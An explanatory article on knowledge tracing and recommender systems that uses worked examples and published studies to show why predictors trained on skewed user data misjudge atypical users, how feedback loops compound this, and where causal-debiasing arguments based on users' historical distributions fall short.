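# Why predictors trained on skewed user data fail for atypical users, and how causal debiasing tries to fix them

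## Predicting what a user will do from what the user has done

Many online services use records of each user's past behaviour to predict what that user will do next. A tutoring program estimates whether a student will answer the next question correctly, and a film site estimates whether a viewer will click on a title. Each service uses a statistical model trained on many people's records and acts on the model's estimates. These estimates are useful on average but can be systematically wrong for atypical users, whose outcomes differ from those of most people with similar records. Some researchers attribute part of this error to correlations in the training data that do not reflect cause and effect. They propose corrections from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions.

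### Two prediction tasks

Knowledge tracing is the task of predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly from the answers so far. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing*, credit the concept to Corbett and Anderson, whose Bayesian Knowledge Tracing dates from 1994. That model assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it, and it keeps a running probability of mastery for each skill. A student with the skill may still slip, and a student without it may guess, so the chance of a correct answer is

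P(correct) = P(mastery) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(mastery)) × guess

With a mastery probability of 0.5, a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, the formula predicts a correct answer with probability 0.55. If the student then answers wrongly, Bayes' rule cuts the mastery probability to 0.11. Allowing for a 10% chance that the student learned the skill from the attempt raises it to 0.20. The next prediction is therefore 0.34, down from 0.55, and anyone can inspect the rule that produced it.

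Later models dropped the assumption that a student has either mastered a skill or not. Performance Factors Analysis counts a student's earlier successes and failures on each skill and converts the weighted counts into the probability of a correct answer. Neural network models appeared in 2015, and most of the models in this literature now derive from them. Liu and colleagues argue that the goal is to estimate the student's state of knowledge, and that predicting answers is only the most common way to check that estimate.

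Recommendation has much the same form. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) describes the usual academic task as predicting preferences from past interactions. Industrial systems serve millions or billions of users and narrow the catalogue in stages, from a quick first selection to a careful final ranking. Each user interacts with only a tiny fraction of the items, so the model has to base most of its predictions about a person on other people's behaviour. It often predicts clicks, because they are plentiful and are usually the first in a series of actions that may end in a purchase.

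### From a record to a score

*Deep Knowledge Tracing*, the paper by Piech, Bassen and colleagues that brought neural networks to the task, follows one student of eighth-grade mathematics on the teaching site Khan Academy. The student answers two square-root problems correctly, gets an exercise on finding an x-intercept wrong, and then attempts 47 more exercises on intercepts and graphs.

The model takes in these answers one at a time, each as a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position encodes both the type of exercise and whether the answer was right. The 69 exercise types in the Khan Academy data therefore require 138 positions. The network combines this list with a vector of 200 numbers from the previous step to produce a new vector of 200 numbers. This new vector is the user representation, which contains everything the model retains about the student. The meaning of each entry comes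 from training rather than from a designer.

To predict whether a student will answer an exercise correctly, the network multiplies each of the 200 numbers in the student's representation by a weight specific to that exercise, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights serve as the exercise's representation. For example, with two numbers instead of 200 and no constant, a student represented by (0.8, −0.4) and an exercise represented by (1.0, 0.5) give 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. The squeezing function 1/(1 + e^−0.6) turns this into a prediction score of 0.65, interpreted as a 65% chance of a correct answer.

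Recommenders follow the same steps. *Deconfounded Recommendation for Alleviating Bias Amplification* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard design, in which the model converts a user's features (an identity number, perhaps age and gender) and an item's features into vectors, and an interaction module combines the vectors into a score for that user and item.

A score matters because of the decisions based on it. Piech and colleagues used theirs to choose a student's next exercise. For each possible exercise, the program calculates what the representation would become after a right answer and after a wrong one, weights the two by their predicted probabilities, and picks the exercise with the best expected result. After 50 exercises, it sent the Khan Academy student back to finding y-intercepts. Piech and colleagues compared ways of ordering exercises on students simulated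 by the same model, so the comparison cannot show whether real pupils would learn more.

Many tutoring systems make a simpler decision, which is whether a student may stop practising a skill and move on. The traditional rule lets the student advance once the model's output reaches 0.95. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, show that the effect of a cutoff depends heavily on what the output measures. They applied a cutoff of 0.80 to records from ASSISTments, an American mathematics tutor. Under Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, 88.9% of the student-and-skill sequences reached the cutoff, compared with 11.3% under the neural model of Piech and colleagues. The Bayesian model outputs the probability that the student has mastered the skill, while the neural model outputs the probability that the student will answer correctly.

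### Training on the average

Before training, the weights are arbitrary. Training adjusts them, a little at a time, so as to lower the model's average loss, where the loss is a penalty for each prediction that depends on how far the score lay from what happened. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, give the general recipe, empirical risk minimisation: add up the loss over all n training cases, divide by n, and look for the weights that make the result smallest. For outcomes with two values the standard penalty is cross-entropy, also called log loss:

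loss = −[ r × ln(p) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p) ]

Here p is the prediction score, and r is 1 for a correct answer (or a click) and 0 otherwise. Suppose a student answers three questions correctly and a fourth wrongly, and the model's scores for them were 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, with an average of 0.51. The wrong answer accounts for more than half of the total. If its score had been 0.99, its loss would have been 4.6, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

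The neural model in the study by Meng and colleagues reached a log loss of 0.55 on ASSISTments, where students answered 62.4% of questions correctly. A model that predicted a 62.4% chance of a correct answer every time would have a log loss of about 0.66.

If ten cases look identical in the data and eight end in a correct answer, the score that minimises their average loss under this formula is 0.8. The model gives all ten cases that score, including those of the two students who will answer incorrectly. This is the intended result of training, since 0.8 is the frequency of correct answers among cases the model cannot distinguish.

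### Accuracy and AUC

Researchers then test the trained model on answers it has not seen, usually from students held out of the training data. A cutoff, normally 0.5, turns each score into a prediction that the answer will be correct or incorrect, and accuracy is the share of these predictions that are right. In the example of four answers, all four scores are above 0.5, so the model predicts that all four answers will be correct. Three of them were correct, so its accuracy is 75%.

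A model's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) tested models on 64,000 answers from 1,600 new students of an online learning platform. A rule that ignored the student and used only how often people get each question right was 66.5% accurate. The best knowledge tracing model was 72.8% accurate, so what it had learned about individual students added about six percentage points. The general-purpose language models tested without fine-tuning did no better than the baseline, but they were small models such as GPT-4o-mini, well behind the best of 2026. A small Llama model fine-tuned on the task reached 71.0%.

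AUC (area under the curve) doesn't require a cutoff. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. In the small example, the three correct answers have predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the wrong answer has 0.7. Two of the three correct answers rank above the wrong one, so the AUC is 2/3, or about 0.67.

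Scores on real data are modest. On ASSISTments, Meng and colleagues report 0.750 for the neural model and 0.567 for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing. On EdNet, a set of Korean test-preparation records, they report 0.628 and 0.571. Piech and colleagues originally reported 0.86 for the neural model on ASSISTments, using a version of the data with 526,000 answers. Later papers use smaller, differently processed versions and find about 0.75, which is a better guide to how well these models predict.

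AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all four scores in the example leaves AUC at 0.67 but lowers accuracy to 25%, because every score now falls below the cutoff. Calibration is a separate property that measures how well scores match actual frequencies, such as whether a score of 0.8 goes with success 80% of the time. Models with similar AUCs can differ greatly in calibration. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), AUC on one ASSISTments dataset ranged from 0.68 to 0.78 across models, while the typical gap between scores and actual frequencies varied about fortyfold, from 0.0006 to 0.0236. For a tutor that compares scores with a fixed threshold, these differences in calibration may matter more than the differences in AUC.

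### Seeing a value and setting it

All of these scores are conditional probabilities, written P(Y|X), which means the probability of an outcome Y among cases where one observes X. X can be an excellent predictor of Y without having any influence on it. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* illustrates this with stained fingers and lung cancer. Stains predict cancer because smoking causes both, so removing the stains does not prevent cancer.

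Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 people smoke, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get cancer. Suppose also that 1,500 of the smokers have stained hands, as do 500 of the non-smokers, such as painters. Among the 2,000 people with stains there are 155 cancers, a rate of 7.8%, and among the 8,000 without stains there are 125, or 1.6%. If someone stained every hand in the population, or cleaned every hand, the rate would be 2.8% either way, because the number of smokers would not change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y|do(X)) for this second kind of rate, the probability of Y when somebody sets X from outside.

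A causal graph shows each variable as a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that changing the first would change the second. In the example, arrows run from smoking to stains and from smoking to cancer, but none runs between stains and cancer. Smoking is a common cause, or confounder, of the other two. A mediator lies between a cause and its effect, as cell damage in the lung does between smoking and cancer. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that to represent setting a variable, we erase the arrows that point into it and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. If the stains come from a bottle of dye, for example, we erase the arrow from smoking to stains, because the stains no longer depend on smoking.

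Wang and colleagues drew such a graph for recommenders. It starts with the user's historical distribution, the share of past clicks in each group of items, such as 70% action films and 30% romance. An arrow runs from this distribution to the user representation, because training fits the representation to the lopsided history. The representation affects the prediction score directly and also through a mediator, the user's apparent liking for whole groups of items. That mediator also depends on the historical distribution, so in this graph the history is a common cause of the representation and the score. An ordinary recommender estimates P(score | user, item), whereas Wang and colleagues want P(score | do(user), item), which removes the arrow from history to representation.

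The notation is easy to write, but computing the effect of setting a variable requires either an experiment or a causal graph. *Causal attribution from retrospective data in Canada's woodland caribou system* explains to ecologists that such a graph must include the common causes, whether or not they were observed. A user representation is an odd thing to experiment on, and Wang and colleagues rule it out as costly and likely to annoy users. The proposed corrections therefore depend on the graph being correct.

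### A high score on a wrong answer

*Disentangled Knowledge Tracing for Alleviating Cognitive Bias* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) applies the graph to tutoring, replacing past clicks with past success rates on each topic. Its motivating example is a weak student who gets 80% of questions wrong, including many simple ones. The model still gives this student a high score on a topic that most people find easy. Because of this overestimate, the tutor recommends exercises that are too hard. The student fails those too, and the record becomes less and less informative about what the student could do.

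Their evidence comes from running Piech and colleagues' model on ASSISTments records. For each topic, they averaged the scores the model gave to answers that turned out wrong. Topics where that average was 0.5 or more were nearly always easy. Conversely, the model gave low scores to answers that strong students got right on hard topics.

This pattern is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the model scores each question before the student answers, and Zhou and colleagues picked out the wrong answers afterwards. In the earlier example of ten indistinguishable cases, the two failures also had a score of 0.8, which was the correct forecast. On a mostly easy topic, any well-calibrated model that can't tell in advance which answers will be wrong will give those answers high scores too. There would be a real fault if weak students as a group had an average score of, say,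 0.8 on the easy topic but got only half of the questions right. Such a gap is plausible. In Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, a wrong answer lowers the next score by a stated rule, whereas a neural network learns how much to lower it from training data, and is fitted mainly to the bulk of that data. Weak students who fail easy topics may be a small part of it.

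## How training data become skewed and what average error hides

Training data can be skewed in several ways. Some kinds of user may be rare, success rates may differ greatly between groups of questions or items, and some answers and choices may be missing from the records more often than others. These skews often occur together, but they cause different errors and need different remedies.

### Rare users, unequal success rates and missing answers

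MovieLens 1M, a collection of film ratings that researchers often use to test recommenders, is a simple example of a dataset with rare users. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1,709 of the dataset's 6,040 users are women, who gave 246,440 of the roughly one million ratings. The men's ratings together therefore count about three times as much as the women's in the average loss. In a tutoring system, the rare users may share an unusual pattern of answers but no personal attribute.

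Unequal success rates can also skew the data, even if all kinds of user are equally common. Zhou and colleagues study large differences in success rates between topics, and Wang and colleagues study a similar imbalance in a user's clicks across kinds of film. If students get 900 out of 1,000 questions on fractions right, the model has only 100 failures to learn from, which is little evidence about what distinguishes the students who fail. Fractions may really be easy for most of these students, so the high success rate is not itself a mistake.

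Selective recording means that some answers never enter the data. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Smoothness Doubly Robust Learning for Debiased Knowledge Tracing*, point out that students skip questions they find too hard or boring, and that tutoring systems choose which exercises to offer. Ideally, a model would predict well for every topic at every point in a student's history, but researchers can compute its error only for questions the student answered. If each question covers one topic and there are 100 topics, at least 99% of the combinations of topic and time have no recorded answer.

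Missing answers do the most harm when the chance of recording an answer depends on whether it would have been right. Suppose a student would get 15 out of 50 hard questions right. If the student skips 25 of them at random, about 30% of the recorded answers will still be right. But if the student skips 25 questions they know they would get wrong, 15 of the 25 recorded answers, or 60%, will be right. A model trained on such records will overestimate the student, and testing it on held-out answers from the same records won't reveal the problem. Zhan and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating propensity, the probability that a given answer enters the data.

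Tutoring systems also cut records short. In *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*, Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek simulated students with Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and then fitted the same kind of model to their answers. When every student answered 20 questions, the fitted values were close to the true ones. When students stopped after three correct answers in a row, as many tutors allow, the fitted values were far off:

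| | True value | Fitted, 20 answers each | Fitted, stop after 3 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the skill at the start | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Learns it at each attempt | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Slip | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Guess | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

This probably happens because the stopping rule removes the long runs of correct answers that would show how rarely a student with the skill slips. The consequences could be serious for a struggling student, because the model with the distorted values treats most errors as slips. With the true values, one wrong answer lowers the probability of mastery from 0.25 to 0.13. With the distorted values, it falls only from 0.72 to 0.70. A new student would also need only two correct answers in a row to reach the usual mastery threshold of 0.95 with the distorted values, instead of four with the true ones.

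### Too little evidence about the individual

A predictor can make large errors for atypical users even when its training records are complete and accurate. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students answering equally hard questions on one topic, 900 get 80% right and 100 get 30% right. Nobody learns or forgets, and the system records every answer. Because there is only one topic, the distribution of success rates across topics can't be a confounder.

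Before a student has answered anything, the model can't know which kind of student it is dealing with. The prediction with the lowest average loss is the overall success rate:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75

A predicted probability of 0.75 is 0.05 too low for the majority and 0.45 too high for the minority. If the model predicts that every answer will be correct, its accuracy is 80% for the majority, 30% for the minority, and 75% overall.

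Now suppose a student answers three questions and gets one right. The chance of this result is 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.096 for a student from the majority and 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.441 for one from the minority. The result is much more typical of the minority, but the majority is nine times as large. About 86 of the 900 students and 44 of the 100 will have this record. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the student belongs to the majority is

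(0.9 × 0.096) / (0.9 × 0.096 + 0.1 × 0.441) = 0.66

and the best prediction for the next answer is

0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.3 = 0.63

This is still more than twice the true success rate of a student from the minority, but it is the correct forecast for the 130 or so students with this record.

No debiasing method can remove this error, because the model has identical evidence about the 44 students and the 86. If a method lowered the score to 0.3, it would be right about the 44 and underestimate the 86 by 0.5. A tutor might still prefer a lower score if exercises that are too hard do more harm than exercises that are too easy. That choice would reduce the more harmful mistakes but make the forecast less accurate overall.

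More answers reduce the error. If the student gets two out of six right, the best prediction falls to 0.45, and if they get three out of ten right, it falls to 0.31. Other information about the student, such as results from a previous course, could also reduce the error.

This complicates any comparison between a group's average score and its actual success rate. After three answers, a perfect model of these 1,000 students would give the minority an average score of 0.58, even though they succeed 30% of the time. The gap of 0.28 comes entirely from lack of evidence, though it looks like bias. A gap like this shows a fault in the model only if the records contain enough information to tell the students apart.

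Little of this shows up in the average loss. Predicting 0.75 for everyone gives an average log loss of 0.56. A model that was given each student's kind would reduce the average only to 0.51, but it would reduce the minority's loss from 1.06 to 0.61. A researcher who looked only at the average could easily conclude that the difference between the models was unimportant.

### One model for slow and fast learners

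Errors of this kind matter most when a system acts on them. In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) simulated tutors that decide when a student may stop practising a skill. Slow learners had a 5% chance of acquiring the skill at each attempt and fast learners had a 30% chance, but the two groups were otherwise identical. Doroudi and Brunskill fitted a single Bayesian Knowledge Tracing model to 200 students, each equally likely to be slow or fast. The model's estimated learning rate was 9.6%, too high for slow learners and too low for fast ones.

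They then applied this model to 5,000 new students of each kind, who practised until the model's estimate of their probability of mastery passed 0.95. Among the slow learners, 5.5% stopped without having learned the skill, compared with 0.3% of the fast learners. The average is 2.9%, below the 5% that the threshold is supposed to allow, so checking only the average would have missed the problem. When each kind of student had a model with the correct learning rate, the figures were 3.0% for slow learners and 2.0% for fast learners.

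A simpler rule, which lets students stop after three correct answers in a row, did worse, leaving 10.3% of slow learners and 0.9% of fast learners without the skill. Requiring five in a row gave better evidence of learning and cut these figures to 0.4% and 0.02%. But it also meant more unnecessary exercises for both slow and fast learners, with the average student who learned the skill doing about ten instead of four.

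Separate models for slow and fast learners are not always enough. Doroudi and Brunskill repeated the experiment with students who improved gradually, which Bayesian Knowledge Tracing does not allow for. When the tutor declared mastery, slow learners had a 49% chance of answering the next question correctly and fast learners had a 60% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group changed the figures to 45% and 56%, which left the gap unchanged. A model that assumed gradual improvement, and estimated each student's ability and learning rate during practice, brought both groups above 95%.

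These simulations have only two kinds of student and one skill, so the percentages are not estimates for real classrooms. The pattern does have some support from real students in Corbett and Anderson's original study, as Doroudi and Brunskill note. The model in that study overestimated below-average students, who received less practice than they needed and did worse on the final test than it predicted.

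### When a tutor's scores choose its next data

In a working service, the model's scores determine which exercises or films a user sees, and the user's responses become training data for the next version of the model. Zhou and colleagues argue that this feedback loop makes the errors of knowledge tracing worse for strong students as well as weak ones, because a tutor that underestimates strong students gives them exercises of little value.

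A loop can also hide a model's errors from the people who evaluate it. Pelánek and colleagues give the example of a tutoring system whose designers wrongly believe that students must master topic A before they can attempt topic B. Students who can do B but not A would disprove this, but the system never offers them B, so it never collects the evidence.

Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek, in *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*, measured how much the choice of model affects the data collected. They simulated 5,000 students, each of whom answered 50 out of 200 questions on two topics. The system chose questions on which its model predicted a particular success rate. They compared each model's choices with those of an ideal model, which was given every student's skill and every question's difficulty. A model with a separate skill rating for each topic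 chose, on average, 30.4 of the 50 questions the ideal model chose. A model that used only how often people got each question right chose 12.0 of them, about as many as random choice would.

They also tested a flawed model that assigned 50 of the questions to the wrong topic. When this model chose the questions, its prediction error was almost the same as the correct model's. The difference was easier to see when simpler models had chosen the questions. When the ideal model chose them, every model had a large error, and even one that always made the same prediction had an error comparable to the others. A good tutor picks questions whose outcome is uncertain, which makes the answers hard for any model to predict. Similar average errors on data from an adaptive tutor are therefore weak evidence that two models would treat students similarly.

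The most recent simulation of such a loop, in *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026), tracks the effects on the students themselves. It followed 10,000 simulated learners over 100 exercises and was repeated 50 times. All learners came from the same distribution of ability, but for 20% of them the system marked 5% of correct answers as wrong. This represents an automatic grader that treats unusual English as a lack of understanding. The tutor matched each exercise to its estimate of the learner's ability, and learners improved most when the exercise matched their actual ability.

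On a scale from 0 to 1, both groups started with an average ability of 0.5. The correctly graded group reached 0.922 and the other group 0.884. The tutor's final estimates were 0.682 and 0.593, so it underestimated both groups, mostly because it was slow to register their improvement. Grading errors added about 0.05 to the underestimate for the second group. When Kamalov and colleagues raised the error rate to 15%, the gap between the groups' final abilities grew from 0.038 to 0.147.

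They explain the growth with a simplified model in which the tutor adjusts difficulty until the recorded success rate reaches a target. If the grader rejects a share e of correct answers, the tutor has to make exercises easier until the true success rate is target/(1 − e). Learning stops once the exercises are too easy, which happens when e reaches

1 − target / (highest success rate at which students still learn)

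With the simulation's settings, the target is 50% and learning stops at a success rate of about 52%, so the critical error rate is only 4%. Real students probably still learn something from exercises they get right slightly more than half the time. In the full simulation, learning declines gradually, and the learners with a 5% error rate kept improving.

The 5% figure also rests on little data. Kamalov and colleagues asked three small language models to grade 40 correct science answers, each written once in standard English and once with errors typical of second-language speakers. One model rejected two of the second-language versions, and the other two models rejected none. The simulation is best read as showing that small grading errors can accumulate, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

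Its comparison of remedies is still useful. Occasionally offering exercises at random only reduced the gap from 0.038 to 0.035. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, halved the gap but left both groups with less ability than before. Kamalov and colleagues' method looks for learners whose estimates stay well below those of their peers. It gives them a slightly harder exercise and, if they pass, raises their estimates to at least the level of that exercise. This reduced the gap to 0.003 and raised the correctly graded group from 0.922 to 0.975. The method works by collecting better evidence about particular learners, which the minority in the example of 1,000 students also needed.

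### Recommenders that learn from their own recommendations

Recommenders have a similar loop, with the added difficulty that a user may click an item because they like it or only because the recommender put it at the top of the list. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) studied this by simulating communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared at every step, and each user chose one item based on its rank in the recommendations and how much the user expected to like it. Chaney and colleagues compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with an ideal recommender that was given everyone's tastes.

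In one version, they trained each recommender once, after 50 steps, and watched the users for another 50. In the other, they retrained it at every step for 90 steps. They measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. After a single training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect faded. With repeated training, all four types of recommender made users more alike than their tastes justified, and this excess similarity grew without making the users better off.

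The users who benefited least from the recommendations were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbours' choices. Chaney and colleagues suggest that the model represents these users' tastes poorly, and warn that average accuracy cannot reveal such unequal effects. Testing on clicks that an earlier recommender influenced also favours new recommenders that resemble the earlier one.

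Mansoury and colleagues used the MovieLens data to look for unequal effects on men and women. Over 20 rounds, three recommenders suggested films, simulated users accepted some of them, and the accepted films joined the users' records. The mix of genres in women's records moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's records did, and it moved towards the average of the original population, which men's ratings dominated. This result partly follows from the design, because the chance that a user accepted a film depended only on its position in the list. A woman with unusual tastes could not turn down a film because it didn't suit her. Mansoury and colleagues describe the change as one in recorded tastes, since the users' real tastes played no part in it.

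*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer simulation that gives users more independence. The researchers started from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, retraining them monthly, and varied the share of choices that followed recommendations from none to all. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all choices. On Amazon, full reliance on one of the recommenders raised the coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm the changes were much smaller, and some recommenders spread attention to less popular artists.

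The effect on individuals is less clear. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), the same group had concluded that the loop makes each person's purchases more varied. The 2026 paper attributes that conclusion to comparing users only at the end of the simulation. By then, those who followed more recommendations had more varied consumption than those who followed fewer, but everyone's consumption had become less varied over time. The decline was similar however many recommendations users followed, so recommendations can't be the whole explanation. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of the items they considered were ones they had often chosen before.

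Feedback loops can also change who uses a service. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) includes a simulation in which each new user's chance of belonging to a group equals that group's current share of users. This rule alone would keep the expected shares constant. But if people who get poor recommendations leave sooner, their group's share will shrink and it will attract fewer newcomers. Users who were already rare in the training data will then become rarer.

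All of these loop simulations depend on assumptions about how people respond to a score. Those assumptions are hard to check against records from a live service because the loop has already affected the records. Pelánek and colleagues recommend that tutoring systems choose a few exercises at random from a reasonable set. They expect this to do students little harm, and it would produce some answers to exercises that the model didn't choose.

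## Past success rate as a confounder

Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both base their corrections on the argument that a user's historical distribution distorts what a model learns about that user. Wang and colleagues give the example of a viewer whose past choices were 70% action films and 30% romances, but whose recommender fills 90% of its slots with action films. Earlier methods rebalanced the final list. Wang and colleagues instead look for a cause inside the model, and conclude that the historical distribution is a confounder of the user representation and the prediction score. Zhou and colleagues make the same argument about success rates in tutoring. If they are right, a model should stop relying on the user's own historical distribution, though this would throw away evidence about the user if they are wrong.

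### The variables and the arrows

The two causal graphs have the same shape, but their variables differ slightly:

| | Film recommender | Tutoring system |
|---|---|---|
| D, historical distribution | Share of the user's clicks in each genre | Student's success rate on each topic |
| U (films) or S (tutoring) | User representation, the vectors learned for the user's features | The student's sequence of right and wrong answers |
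| M, group-level representation | A vector for how much the user likes each genre | The model's hidden vector for the student's knowledge of each topic |
| I (films) or Q (tutoring) | The film's features, such as its genre | The question and its topic |
| Y | Prediction score | Prediction score |

In the film graph, arrows run from D to U, from D and U to M, and from U, M and I to Y. D and U together fully determine the value of M, written M(d, u). The direct arrow from U to Y represents the user's liking for a particular film rather than for its genre. Wang and colleagues include M because many recommenders use genre as a feature and so learn genre preferences, at least implicitly.

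Suppose an action film and a romance suit the viewer equally well, and the direct path contributes 0.2 to each film's total. Because of the 70/30 history, the path through M adds 0.4 for the action film and subtracts 0.4 for the romance. The totals are 0.6 and −0.2, which become scores of 0.65 and 0.45 when squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues call the resulting correlation between user and score spurious because the difference comes from the genre, not the film.

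### How the user's own history enters the score

The derivation starts from the probability that an ordinary recommender estimates, P(Y | u, i). The graph allows us to write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. We then sum over the possible values of D and M and divide by the probability of the given user and item. The item's own probability cancels, which leaves

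P(Y | u, i) = Σ_d Σ_m [P(u | d) × P(d) / P(u)] × P(Y | u, i, m) × P(m | d, u)

By Bayes' rule, the part in square brackets equals P(d | u):

P(Y | u, i) = Σ_d Σ_m P(d | u) P(m | d, u) P(Y | u, i, m)

Since d and u determine M, the sum over m has only one non-zero term:

P(Y | u, i) = Σ_d P(d | u) P(Y | u, i, M(d, u))

Finally, each user has only one history, d_u. P(d | u) is therefore 1 for that history and 0 for every other, which leaves

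P(Y | u, i) = P(Y | u, i, M(d_u, u))

The user's history thus affects the score twice, through the representation u and through M. According to Wang and colleagues, the more action films a user has clicked, the higher the model scores every other action film, including poor ones. Zhou and colleagues follow the same steps with s and q in place of u and i. Wang and colleagues use backdoor adjustment, which replaces P(d | u) with P(d) so that the score reflects all users' histories.

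The algebra is correct, but it only restates what the graph assumes. The last line would be the same for a model that used history perfectly, so it can't show that the influence of history is harmful. Wang and colleagues accept that this influence can help some users, such as people who watch only action films and dislike everything else.

In tutoring, the derivation also fails to explain the error that motivates it. Zhou and colleagues want to know why a weak student gets a high score on an easy topic. But D is the student's own success rate, so if the student has failed most questions on the topic, D is low there and the path through M should lower the score. A score that is still too high probably reflects how well other students do on the topic. The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is also about other students, because they sort topics by the success rate of all students together.

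Even weak students have higher success rates on easy topics than on hard ones, so a predictor should give them somewhat higher scores on the easy topics. If it scored by topic alone, that would belong on the arrow from Q to Y, which Zhou and colleagues set aside, and explaining it would not require a confounder.

### Equal ratings and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues support their diagnosis with a factorization machine, a standard type of recommender, trained on the MovieLens ratings. Among films that a user rated the same, such as 4 out of 5, the model gave higher scores to those from the user's majority genre. If the user liked the films equally, only the distribution of genres in the user's history seems able to explain the difference.

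But this comparison selects films by their outcome. In training, every film rated 4 or 5 was a positive case, and the negative cases were random films that the user had not interacted with. The score therefore estimates how likely the user is to choose and like a film, and the user did both for every film rated 4. If a user would choose and like 70 of 100 action films and 30 of 100 romances, and the model can't tell the films within a genre apart, the best possible scores are 0.7 for each action film and 0.3 for each romance. Among the films this user rates 4, the action films will still score 0.7 and the romances 0.3, even though the model is as accurate as it can be.

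*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) uses supermarket sales to explain the general problem. On a day when a product sells no units, even a perfect forecast was too high, because expected sales are always above zero. Evaluators should therefore group cases by forecast and compare each group's average outcome with its forecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that evaluating only extreme outcomes makes even the most skilful forecasts look bad when the outcomes are noisy. Answers to exercises are noisy too, as AUCs of around 0.75 suggest.

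As noted earlier, the chart by Zhou and colleagues has the same flaw, because it averages scores separately for wrong and right answers. If a perfectly calibrated model's scores are p, its average score for wrong answers is

average of p(1 − p) / average of (1 − p)

Let p be the model's score for an answer. On an easy topic where half the scores are 0.9 and half are 0.7, the average score for wrong answers is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p, or 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. On a hard topic where half the scores are 0.3 and half are 0.1, the average score for right answers is the average of p² divided by the average of p, or 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. Both figures fit the pattern in the chart, although this model has no bias.

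Zhou and colleagues also examined the tutoring model's wrong predictions. On topics with a success rate of at least 0.7, students had answered incorrectly in 90% of these cases. On topics with a success rate of 0.3 or less, they had answered correctly in 95%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to careless mistakes and lucky guesses. However, a rule that always predicted the more common outcome on each topic would give 100% for both figures, because it could only be wrong when the less common outcome occurred.

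Better evidence would come from comparing genres among films with similar scores, a comparison that neither chart shows. For users with 70/30 histories, one could take all the films that the model scores at about 0.6. If these users go on to choose and like 50% of the action films and 70% of the romances, the model overrates action, the majority genre.

### How correct scores can turn 70% into 90%

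A recommender can also fill most of its list with the majority genre even when all its scores are correct. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has played 70 romances and 30 action films. If the recommender has no information about individual films, it gets the most hits by recommending only romances, since 70% of its recommendations will match the genre the user chooses. Picking genres at random in the proportions 70 to 30 would match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

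A recommender that knows more about the films may still recommend only romances to a user whose history is 70% romances and 30% action films. From a larger MovieLens dataset, Steck estimates that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth most popular. This user is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to play a romance as an action film. If the top films of the two genres are equally popular within their genres, the tenth most popular romance is still 2.33/2.1 = 1.11 times as likely to be played as the most popular action film, so a list of the ten most likely films will contain only romances. With a history of 65% romances and 35% action films, the ratio would fall to 0.88, and the most popular action film would make the list.

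Every probability in this example is correct, so there is no spurious correlation to remove. The imbalance comes from ranking films by probability and keeping the top ten. Steck notes that drawing films at random according to their probabilities would preserve the user's balance of genres but make the recommendations less accurate. A service may still want to build a more balanced list because people like variety, whether or not D is a confounder.

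### A cause or a summary

For D to be a confounder in these graphs, it must be a cause of the user representation. But Wang and colleagues calculate D from the user's clicks, by averaging how far each clicked film belongs to each genre. Training produces the user representation from the same clicks, and an ordinary recommender never calculates D. A graph of these steps would have arrows from the clicks to D and to the representation, but none from D to the representation.

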